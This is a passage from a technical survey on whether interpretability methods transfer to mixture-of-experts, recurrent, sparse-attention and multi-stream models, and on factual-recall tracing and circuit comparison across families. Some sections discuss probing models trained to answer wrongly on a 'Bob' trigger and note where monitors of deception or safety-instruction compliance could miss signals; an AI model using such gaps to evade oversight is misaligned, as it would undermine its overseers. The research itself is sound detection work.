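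For one token in one prompt, though, Qwen3 takes only one path, through 384 of its 6,144 experts. A search with frozen routing can ignore the rest. The large numbers matter when a researcher lets the routing change or wants a circuit that holds for many prompts. Xu and colleagues considered 48 possible replacements in each of three layers, which already gives 6,912 combinations of two and 110,592 of three. They tested 32 combinations per question. Adding up the measured effects of single replacements identified only 69% of the five most influential combinations in Qwen3.6 and 77% in Gemma 4, so testing replacements one at a time can't reliably substitute for testing combinations.

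Early circuit tracing suggests that only a small part of a path matters. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied Arora and colleagues' neuron-tracing method to Gemma 4 26B-A4B on 23 short prompts, including code, arithmetic and factual recall. They used the Gini index to measure how unevenly influence was spread across the experts in a layer, where 0 means perfectly even and values near 1 mean that one expert has almost all of it. The average was 0.92. It would have been 0.62 if each token's influence had been divided equally among its eight active experts. The top two routed experts accounted for over half of the routed influence.

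In most layers, however, the shared expert had more influence than all the routed experts together, and pruning removed every routed neuron from the last five layers of the graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know whether the routed experts really matter so little there or the method underestimates their influence. The method uses gradients, so it leaves out any influence a component has by changing which experts later layers select. Repeating some of the ablations with free routing would show how much this omission matters.

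Few ready-made tools can trace circuits in MoE models. The open-source package *circuit-tracer* represents circuits as graphs, but the models listed on its PyPI page are all dense except gpt-oss-20b. For that model, the package uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to several later ones. Training these transcoders takes a lot of compute, and Barez and colleagues put the training time for a model with 9 billion parameters at thousands of GPU-hours. The transcoder replaces the routers along with the experts, so the graph shows features but not which experts ran or how close a router came to selecting others. A researcher who uses the package on gpt-oss-20b should therefore record the router scores separately and check whether an intervention suggested by the graph changes the selected experts.

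## Models that replace attention layers or the single residual stream

An MoE model still has attention heads whose patterns a researcher can plot, and a single residual stream that every layer adds to. Several open-weight models from 2026 lack one or both. Some replace most attention layers with recurrent ones, some discard most of a long text before any head attends to it, and some have several parallel residual streams.

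| Model | Recurrent layers | Token selection before attention | Several residual streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 of 32 layers | No | No |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Three of every four layers | In the remaining layers | Four, with gated reading |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | In 21 of 43 layers | Four |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | No | In 38 of 40 layers | Yes, in a revised form |
| Kimi K3 | 69 of 93 layers | No | A different change, Attention Residuals |
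| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 of 93 layers | In the remaining layers | — |

Developers have good reasons for these changes. The Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that replacing three-quarters of a test model's attention layers with recurrent ones raised the model's average score on nine benchmarks from 49.9% to 53.8%.

### Recurrent layers

Instead of the keys and values of all earlier tokens, the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen's models keep one fixed-size matrix $S_t$ per head and update it at each token:

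$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t^{\top} q_t .$$

The decay $\alpha_t$ scales down everything in the state. The write strength $\beta_t$ sets how far the new value $v_t$ replaces whatever the state held under the key $k_t$. Both $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the token. The layer doesn't compute a weight for each earlier token, so there is no attention pattern to plot. *dQwen3.5* (2026) lists 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers in Qwen3.5-9B. A standard search for previous-token heads would therefore cover a quarter of the layers, and finding none would not be evidence about the other 24.

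A researcher can recover something like a pattern by unrolling the recurrence:

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad w_{tj} = \beta_j\; q_t^{\top} M_t M_{t-1} \cdots M_{j+1}\, k_j, \qquad M_i = \alpha_i\,(I - \beta_i k_i k_i^{\top}).$$

These weights are exact, but unlike attention weights, they need not sum to one, they can be negative, and each depends on every token in between. Suppose two tokens have keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, both gates are close to 1, and the query at the second token is $(0, 1)$. The query doesn't match the first key, yet the first token's weight is about −0.48. This is because writing the second value involved subtracting what the state already held under a similar key, and that subtraction affects what the query reads. The weight can't be computed with a fixed QK matrix from the two tokens alone.

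Each Gated DeltaNet layer also runs a short convolution over neighboring tokens before it computes keys and values. The convolution can pass information from one token to the next, which requires a previous-token head in GPT-2. A model might therefore perform the first step of induction without one.

Interventions on single tokens also need to be redefined. *TokenGate* (2026) speeds up models by biasing attention scores to drop unimportant tokens. It had to treat Qwen3.5's recurrent layers differently because they have no attention scores and their state cannot be pruned token by token. Judging from the formula, the nearest equivalent to masking token $j$ is to set $\beta_j$ to zero, so that the token writes nothing to the state. Its content would still reach the next few tokens through the convolution.

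### The first transfer tests, on Mamba and RWKV

Before hybrids became common, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three older interpretability methods on the fully recurrent language models Mamba and RWKV in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* All three methods need only the residual stream at each layer.

Steering the residual stream with the average difference between activations for two opposite behaviors changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba-2.8B and 0.2 in BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text. It had little effect on sycophancy or refusal in several of the models. Adding a vector to the recurrent state also worked. Steering both the residual stream and the state did slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two, probably because a change to the residual stream already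 alters the state.

The tuned lens needed no change. At every layer, it predicted the next token better than the logit lens did, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's early layers, both lenses mostly returned the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to the fact that Mamba uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which is unrelated to recurrence.

The third test, the closest to a safety application, used models trained to answer wrongly whenever the prompt mentioned "Bob" and checked whether probes could find the right answer in their activations. The probes were trained only on easy questions that mentioned "Alice", which the models had learned to answer correctly, and were tested on hard "Bob" questions. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM, a transformer (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On two of the eleven tasks,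 both arithmetic, probes averaged about 0.5 in both models. An anomaly detector meant to flag the "Bob" cases did slightly worse on Mamba, scoring 0.76 to 0.82 compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM. The main table greatly overstates Mamba's advantage for a probe trained on contrasting pairs. It gives BTLM 0.52 and Mamba 0.76, but the appendix gives BTLM 0.71, which matches the average of its eleven task scores.

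Newer results support the same conclusion. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' comparison of lenses, the plain logit lens did about as well on Qwen3.5-9B as on OLMo 3 7B, although three-quarters of the Qwen model's layers are recurrent. Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders also ran on a hybrid, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and the difficulties came from its mixture-of-experts layers. A tool that takes one vector per token doesn't depend on how the model moved information between tokens to produce that vector.

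The claim that head-based tools transfer worse is based mainly on the models' formulas, which contain no attention pattern to analyze. Paulo and colleagues didn't test any circuit methods, so they found no failures of those methods. Researchers have attempted circuit analysis without an attention pattern. For example, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) studied the "Mary and John" task in a recurrent model. But as of November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed basic questions as open, including how recurrent states store information and how to trace causes across state updates.

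### What the recurrent state carries in a hybrid

Patching works on hybrid models if the researcher patches components those models have. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, which combines attention with Mamba. After each model processed a context, they kept either the stored keys and values or the recurrent state, reset the other, and asked a question.

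With only the keys and values, the models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy at looking up a dictionary entry or a list item, but they got none right with only the recurrent state. For an instruction such as "Answer only in French", the recurrent state alone preserved 70% to 80% of the normal accuracy, while the keys and values alone gave about 1%. Models with only the keys and values could still name the requested language, but they answered in English.

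Resetting half of a model's memory creates a combination that never occurs in normal use, so the mismatch could cause some of the loss. To check this, Afendulev and colleagues combined the keys and values from one real context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the facts in the answer came from the first context and the language came from the second.

This result could be a problem for developers who check whether a hybrid model is following a safety instruction by measuring how much its heads attend to that instruction. If safety instructions behave like the language instruction, strong attention would show that the model can retrieve the instruction, but the measurement would miss the part of the model that makes it comply. The study covers only language and persona instructions in small models, so whether safety instructions work the same way still needs to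 be tested.

The recurrent state holds some content, but imprecisely. After a list including "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only the recurrent state often answered that "sleep" had been on it. This matters for interpreting Qwen3.8-27B's perfect score in the memory experiment by Zhou and colleagues, because masking an old record left the recurrent state intact. If that model resembles Qwen3.5-4B, its state probably couldn't have supplied an exact number, though a unit such as "hours" is closer to the kind of general association that survived.

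### Selecting tokens before attention

Sparse attention keeps ordinary heads but restricts what they can attend to. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the procedure. The layer first compresses the keys and values of every $m$ tokens into one entry. A small separate network, the indexer, then scores each entry $s$ for the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_h w_{t,h}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(q^{I}_{t,h} \cdot k^{I}_{s}\big).$$

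The layer keeps the $k$ highest-scoring entries, and all its heads attend only to those and to a short window of recent, uncompressed tokens. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 layers keep the top 512 entries. Another 20 layers skip the selection but compress 128 tokens into each entry.

A plot of attention weights from such a layer looks normal, but a weight of zero can mean either that the head scored the entry low or that the indexer ranked it 513th and the head never scored it. The head's QK circuit isn't enough to tell which happened, because the indexer has its own weights. A high weight is also less specific than in GPT-2, since it applies to a block of tokens rather than a single token. The weights needn't sum to one either, because DeepSeek-V4 adds a learned term to the softmax denominator that lets a head attend to almost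 nothing.

In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), some layers reuse the entries that an earlier layer selected, so patching the earlier layer's indexer can change which entries heads can attend to several layers later. Qwen's version selects entries separately in each layer, but its developers first trained the indexer to imitate the summed attention of all heads. A token that only one head attends to receives a small share of that sum, so the indexer might drop it.

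Short test prompts hide these effects because a layer that keeps 512 entries drops nothing when the prompt produces only 20. A researcher could map the circuit for "Mary and John" sentences in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and verify it with ablations without ever seeing the indexer exclude an entry. The same circuit could then fail in a long document because the indexer left out the sentence that names Mary.

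Patching in a long text has the same problem as in an MoE model, because a small change can replace one of the top 512 entries with another. Researchers can again run the intervention once with the selection frozen and once with it free to change.

### Several residual streams

Methods that need only a vector per layer run into trouble when the model has more than one. Hyper-connections replace the residual stream with $n$ parallel streams, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X_l$. Each attention or MLP layer $F_l$ computes

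$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l).$$

The row $A_l$ combines the streams into one input vector, the column $C_l$ distributes the output among them, and the matrix $B_l$ mixes the streams. All three depend on the token. DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) stabilized training by requiring the entries of $B_l$ to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to one.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has four residual streams of 4,096 numbers each, so "the residual stream at layer 20" could mean any one of the four, their sum, all 16,384 numbers together, or the input that the next layer computes from them. Code that expects one vector will stop with an error if it is given the full 4 × 4,096 matrix, but it will run without one on a single stream or an average of the four.

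The sum has one convenient property. Because each column of $B_l$ sums to one, mixing cancels out:

$$\mathbf{1}^{\top} X_{l+1} = \mathbf{1}^{\top} X_l + (\mathbf{1}^{\top} C_l)\, F_l(A_l X_l).$$

The sum of the streams accumulates layer outputs much as GPT-2's residual stream does, except that each output is multiplied by a number that varies by token. In DeepSeek-V4 this is only approximate, because the model enforces the constraint by repeated rescaling. However, each layer reads a weighted mix of the streams rather than their sum. If one stream holds +2 along some direction and another holds −2, these values cancel in the sum, but a layer that reads mostly from the first stream still receives a strong signal.

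Whether it is enough to train an SAE on a single stream depends on the model. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) trained crosscoders like those in Chaudhari and colleagues' MoE comparison, but across the four streams of one model. In their small model, most features from layer 4 onward belonged mainly to one stream, which was also the stream that layers read from and wrote to the most. An SAE trained on that stream alone would have missed fairly little.

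Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, found a different arrangement in the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where a typical layer draws on about two streams and the streams it uses depend on its depth. Streams 0 and 1 dominated reading at 32 of 44 places in the first half of the model, and streams 2 and 3 did so at 36 of 42 in the second half. A researcher who validated a single-stream SAE on the small model and then trained one on stream 0 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash would get ordinary-looking features but miss much of what the later layers read.

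A stream's number may not refer to the same content in every layer. According to *cmHC* (2026), mixing can settle near a permutation, which moves the content of one stream into another. A lens that follows "stream 2" through the layers would then switch to different content without warning. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this is mainly a concern in the first half of the layers. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the mixing matrices in layers 22 to 42 with the identity, perplexity rose by only 1.9%, compared with 41% for the earlier layers. Replacing each early matrix with its average over many tokens raised perplexity by only 0.2%, so a researcher could use fixed matrices to trace how content moves between streams.

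It isn't safe to ignore a stream just because it resembles another. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) zeroed pairs of streams in a 781-million-parameter model and then restored one stream from each pair. When they zeroed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage and restoring stream 1 undid 67%, although the two had similar representations. They kept the mixing weights fixed at their original values, so the results don't include any rerouting between streams. Freezing experts in an MoE model has the same limitation.

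The layer's input, $A_l X_l$, may be the most natural replacement for the old residual stream when training a probe or an SAE. It is a single vector of the usual size and contains exactly what that layer can use. But it leaves out whatever the streams are carrying for later layers, so finding no sign of deception in one layer's input does not rule out deception in the model. A probe on all four streams together avoids that gap, but it has four times as many inputs and is more likely to fit noise when labelled examples are scarce.

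## Whether findings about factual recall and circuits hold across model families

Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 have a single residual stream and an attention layer and MLP in every block, so a tool that patches whole layers runs on them just as it did on GPT-2. If it gives different results on them, the models may work differently. Researchers have studied this most closely for factual recall. They located it in the MLPs of GPT-style models and built editing methods on that result, but a 2025 study of Qwen models seemed to locate it elsewhere.

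### Causal tracing and the edits built on it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, using 1,000 prompts it could complete correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". When they added noise to the token vectors of the subject (here, the Space Needle), the average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored clean activations to see how much of the probability returned.

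The places that mattered were the last subject token in the early and middle layers and the last prompt token in the late layers. The latter is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the last subject token, clean MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 percentage points and clean attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that these MLPs look up facts about the subject once the model has read the subject's full name, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the prompt.

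Their editing method, ROME, treats the second MLP matrix $W_2$ as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k_*$ is the vector of neuron activations at the last subject token. Gradient descent finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and one formula writes the pair into the weights:

$$\hat{W}_2 = W_2 + \frac{(v_* - W_2 k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}.$$

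The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}_2$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, while any key $k$ with $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k = 0$ keeps its old value. A gated MLP also ends in a matrix that maps keys to values, so ROME runs on newer models, with the product of the two signals as the key.

Successfully editing a fact at one layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there, so editing success in a new model family doesn't show where that family stores its facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each one at several layers. The editing method ROME changed the answer almost perfectly at every layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

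### Three tests on seventeen models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models, using 100 facts that each model knew. They ran three tests, all at the last subject token. The restoration test is the causal tracing described above. The severing test, also from Meng and colleagues, restores a clean residual stream but holds the attention or MLP outputs at their corrupted values, to check whether the recovery depends on them. The knockout test sets the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers to zero.

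The table gives the results for the four models they discuss most. The last two columns show how much of the recovered probability disappeared when they severed the layers where the effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Where restoration works best | Lost by severing attention | Lost by severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Early MLPs | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Early MLPs | 11% | 89% |
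| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Early attention | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Early attention | 0% | 84% |

The restoration test separates the two Qwen-based models from the others, but the severing test does not. In the severing test, Qwen2.5-1.5B is closer to Llama than GPT-2 XL is. Choe and colleagues decided that severing fails to suppress attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer, so they relied on the knockout test instead. In that test, blocking early attention did substantial damage in both Qwen-based models, and the researchers concluded that these models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

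They are probably right that severing underestimates attention, but there is a simpler reason. The severing test restores the last subject token and leaves noise on the rest of the name. In "Angela Merkel", an attention head at "Merkel" that fetches information from "Angela" would fetch noise anyway, so replacing its output with the corrupted version changes little. The restoration test instead puts back the output that the head computed when the whole name was clean.

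This also suggests another interpretation of the Qwen result, in which early attention puts the name together and the MLPs then recall the fact, as in GPT-2. Restoring clean attention would then help, and knocking it out would hurt, because the MLPs need its output to identify the subject. Choe and colleagues partly addressed this by testing 100 single-token subjects, and early attention still mattered more in the Qwen-based models. That weakens the explanation but doesn't exclude it, since attention can still carry a token's identity to the MLPs when the token attends to itself. A more direct test would restore the clean attention outputs while holding the MLPs at their corrupted values. If the right answer still came back, the attention layers would be supplying the fact itself.

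The knockout test measures whether a model's top predictions are related to the subject, not whether the model gives the right answer. Choe and colleagues counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, using a similarity threshold of 0.7. They wanted to credit synonyms, but at that threshold "computer" matches "laptop" (0.71) and "movie" doesn't match "cinema" (0.68). Zeroing five early layers can also damage a model in general, as Venkatesh's ablations in layer 0 of Qwen2.5 may have done.

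### Architecture or training

Choe and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, but Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 have nearly the same architecture. Both use RoPE, SwiGLU, grouped-query attention and RMSNorm on the input of each layer. None of these changes can explain the result alone, because Llama has all of them and still resembles GPT-2 XL. An appendix to the paper rules out simple explanations based on the number of heads, MLP width or vocabulary size. For example, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B have MLPs of similar width (14,336 and 13,824 neurons), but only the Llama model resembles GPT-2 XL.

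Qwen2.5 adds learned bias vectors to its queries, keys and values, and Llama doesn't, a difference they didn't examine. Combined with RoPE, these biases let a head favor tokens at a certain distance, whatever those tokens are, which might help early heads gather the pieces of a name. GPT-2 also has such biases but no RoPE, while GPT-J has RoPE without these biases. Meng and colleagues noticed in 2022 that early attention mattered more in GPT-J than in GPT-2, so the biases can't be the full explanation. Qwen3 dropped them, so it is a convenient model for repeating the three tests, although it also normalizes queries and keys and had different training data.

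The families also differ in tokenizer, training data and training recipe, and any of these could matter. Comparing the 17 models doesn't help much to separate these effects. The four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen2.5 and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its R1 model, and most behave like the model they started from. That leaves three groups of independently trained models (GPT, Llama and Qwen), each with its own data.

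Models within each group also differ. GPT-2 Large shows a strong contribution from early attention, although it differs from GPT-2 XL only in size and random initialization. Llama-3.2-3B looks like GPT-2 in the restoration test, but it depends on early attention in the knockout test. The 7B DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. If two sizes of GPT-2 can differ this much, a difference between Llama and Qwen need not come from architecture.

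To find out whether the architecture or the training data causes the pattern, researchers would have to train both architectures on both datasets, with several random seeds for each combination, though small models would be enough.

### The part of the result that carries over

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also ran causal tracing on a Qwen and a Llama model, and found much less difference between them. In both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the main site was in the MLPs of the early and middle layers at the last subject token. Early attention also contributed in Qwen, but less than the MLPs did. For the facts each model was most confident about, restoration at the best point of this site recovered 86% of the lost probability in Llama and 77% in Qwen. For the least confident third, it recovered about 72% in both. Choe and colleagues write in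 their appendix that MLPs and attention both contribute in Qwen's early layers. Both papers therefore support the claim that Qwen relies more on early attention than Llama does, but not the stronger claim that Qwen stores its facts in attention instead of MLPs.

Park and Jo were mainly interested in masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using context from both sides. They found the same site in two of these, LLaDA and Dream, though the effect was weaker and more spread out. Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights and kept the secondary attention effect through training on a quite different objective. Single-word edits worked in the diffusion models, but editing got much worse as the new answer grew longer, because the edit had been optimized only for a fully blank answer. They fixed much of this by also optimizing it for partly filled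 answers.

The early site at the last subject token also appears in Mamba, which has no attention or MLPs. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared the recurrent Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b on 400 facts. Instead of adding noise to the subject, they swapped it for another one, such as Michael Jordan for Pelé. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token helped recover the original answer in Mamba's early and middle layers, as in Pythia. Pythia's MLPs act at this site and not at the later one, but no component of Mamba acts only at the early site. ROME edits also worked on any of the three large matrices in a Mamba block, over a wide range of layers.

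The token position and rough depth of factual recall carry over across model families. Researchers have found causal effects at the last subject token, in the early or middle layers, in GPT-2, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, Llama, Qwen2.5, LLaDA and Mamba. The component responsible varies more. In GPT-2 it is the MLP, which Mamba doesn't have as a separate block.

The same weights can also recall facts at different sites when the input changes. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) studied LLaVA models, which feed images into an existing language model. It reports that the underlying language models used early MLPs and early attention at the tokens naming an entity. When a picture showed the entity instead, only the later site at the end of the prompt was active. Recall sites traced in the language model would therefore be wrong for the same layers inside LLaVA when the entity appears in an image.

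There may also be no single layer that holds a fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, let only a chosen set of layers process the name in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The layers in between received activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the chosen layers were enough, and the researchers looked for sets from which no layer could be dropped. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most also had at least one alternative set, which was deeper and longer. Because of this redundancy, restoring one site can recover an answer even though removing that site has little effect, so tests like those of Choe and colleagues can give conflicting results without either being faulty. However, the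 method treats each layer as a whole, so it can't show whether attention or the MLP was responsible.

### Comparing circuits between models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared interpretability methods on four tasks and five models, but its results don't show that the circuits match across models. A method could score well on all five models while finding a different circuit in each. Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep were best at finding circuits. For locating a variable that the model computes along the way, the best method was distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant directions from labelled examples. SAE features did no better than plain neurons. A follow-up competition, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), reports that nonlinear methods further improved the locating of variables. These results help in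 choosing a tool for a new model.

Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) compared the circuits themselves in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*. They built graphs of transcoder features for several tasks, matched features between models by how their activations correlate, and measured overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number found in either circuit.

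| Models compared | Modular arithmetic | Factual questions | Pronoun resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 and Llama | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia and Llama | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Llama-7B and Llama-70B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

In the text, they summarize this as 52% to 82% similarity for arithmetic circuits, although the lowest arithmetic figure in their table is 68%. There is a bigger problem with the sizes of the circuits. If circuits $E_1$ and $E_2$ have different numbers of connections, then

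$$\frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|} \le \frac{\min(|E_1|, |E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|, |E_2|)}.$$

The paper lists 3,412 connections for arithmetic in Llama-7B and 8,923 in Llama-70B, so their overlap can't exceed 0.38, but the table gives 0.82. For factual questions, the limit is 0.53 and the table gives 0.74. The paper may have merged connections in a step it doesn't describe, which could explain the discrepancy, but without that explanation these figures aren't usable evidence for transfer. The graphs also leave out attention, which is very important for working out what a pronoun refers to. A network trained on known circuits from small models guided the search in the large ones, which could itself make the results look alike.

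Even a correctly computed overlap between circuits needs a baseline. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models. Circuits found by one method for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while circuits found by two methods for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. With one of the methods, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. Most of the overlap came from MLP blocks that appeared in nearly every circuit. An overlap of 0.5 between two models might therefore mean only that both circuits contain general-purpose parts. To show more, a study would have to compare that figure with the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks in the same two models.

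Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to a task, but they varied from one example to the next. A typical neuron circuit for one example shared only about 4% of its neurons with the circuit for the whole task, compared with 89% for circuits made of heads and MLP blocks.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare how two models do a task rather than counting the parts they share. They make variants of one model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its way of doing the task unchanged. They then check whether a similarity measure can distinguish these variants from the second model. A score near 1 means the measure can't distinguish them, so the two models probably use the same method. On small transformers with hand-written algorithms, the score was high for two versions of one algorithm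 and averaged 0.01 between algorithms that sort a list and algorithms that count its entries.

On the "Mary and John" task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 Small and Medium and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. It also counts against *CircuitKIT*'s description of the circuit as "architecture-independent in principle". Two pairs of models, one of them Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Medium, were exceptions and scored higher than the rest. As with Llama and Qwen, the cause of the difference between families is unclear, because Pythia and GPT-2 differ in their data as well as in their position encoding and the order of their layers.

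### Similar representations

Some researchers argue for transfer more indirectly, from how similar the activations of different models are. In the main part of their study, Usama and Chang gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 models and compared all 91 pairs with a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). If each row of $X$ and $Y$ holds one model's activations for one problem, with the average subtracted, then

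$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}.$$

The similarity score is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. The researchers divided each model at its "decision layer", the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average similarity was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. From this they infer that findings about how models process their input, including induction heads and factual recall, should transfer between architectures, while findings about late reasoning circuits should not. They didn't test whether any such finding transfers.

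One of Usama and Chang's controls undermines the inference. Models with random weights had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. A model with random weights stores no facts and has no induction heads, so a score of 0.875 can't be a sign that two models share either. They accept that much of the similarity comes from the architecture rather than learning. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), which is hard to explain if similarity reflects a shared way of solving problems.

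The drop after the decision layer could be more informative, because it suggests that models diverge. But elsewhere the paper reports a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers, and it isn't clear how this fits with 0.274. A low score also doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, since two models could use the same kind of head while most of their activations encode other things.

### Findings that have held up

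Direct measurements are better evidence than any similarity score that induction heads recur across model families. The studies by Bento and Li and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* together found these heads, or the copying behavior that depends on them, in GPT-2, Pythia, SmolLM2, TinyLlama and Mistral. These five families were trained separately, but the last three have almost the same design, so they represent roughly three designs. The small latent-attention model trained by S and colleagues adds a fourth, though its induction heads are weaker. Researchers had to search for the heads again in each model because their layer and number differ.

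Researchers have also found linear directions in five model families, counting the recurrent Mamba. Reblitz-Richardson worked with a refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and others have steered Gemma-2-2B, BTLM and Mamba by adding a vector to the residual stream, although the effects in BTLM and Mamba were small. The method transfers between models, but a refusal direction from Llama has no meaning in OLMo's coordinates, so each new model needs its own labelled examples, its own direction and a check that changing the direction changes the model's behavior.

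## Software errors and the checks that reveal them

To look for induction heads or refusal directions in a new model, researchers use software that reads and changes the model's activations. If that software handles RoPE, gated MLPs or shared keys incorrectly, the error can look like a real difference between models.

### Rewriting a model or attaching to it

Most open-weight models come with code for Hugging Face's Transformers library, and researchers usually treat that code as the reference version. Interpretability libraries add hooks, points where a researcher can read or replace an activation.

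TransformerLens originally loaded each model's weights into its own transformer code. The same activation had the same name in every supported model, so an experiment written once ran on all of them. But the maintainers had to fit each new architecture into the shared code, and if they missed a detail, they got a slightly different model. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls any divergence from the Hugging Face version "a latent source of bugs".

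NNsight attaches to the original code instead. It gives access to the inputs and outputs of all PyTorch modules, the building blocks of the model's code (*NNsight and NDIF*, 2024). This keeps the developer's calculations, but also the developer's module names, which differ between GPT-2 and Llama. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) adds a layer on top of NNsight that gives modules the same names across models. TransformerLens moved to a similar design with version 3.0 in April 2026. Attaching to the original code avoids most errors in the calculation, but a researcher can still misunderstand what a name refers to.

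### Errors in rewritten models

TransformerLens' *Releases* lists several past errors. Version 2.3.0 added Gemma 2 2B, and version 2.3.1 corrected the attention scale for Gemma 2. Version 2.8.0 added Llama 3.1, and version 2.8.1 corrected that model's rotary base. Version 2.15.1 fixed Llama's RoPE again. The notes don't give the size of any of these errors, so someone who published results from version 2.8.0 can't tell from them how much the results were affected.

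A wrong rotary base does little harm at short range. If the software used the default base of 10,000 for a model trained with 500,000, and each head had 128 dimensions, the fastest of the 64 pairs of dimensions would still turn by one radian per token. The 33rd pair would turn by 0.01 radians per token instead of 0.0014, so after 100 tokens it would have turned by 1 radian instead of 0.14. The model might therefore seem to work on short test sentences but fail to retrieve information from a long document.

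The reference version of Gemma 2 9B contained a scaling error, so a library that copied the error would have matched the reference perfectly. The model divides attention scores by the square root of a number in its configuration file. That number was 224 until *9B*, a change danielhanchen proposed on Hugging Face, replaced it with 256, citing a correction in Google's own code. The old value made every score 7% too large. If one token should score 5 points above another, the error raises the gap to about 5.35, which increases the ratio of their attention weights by 41%.

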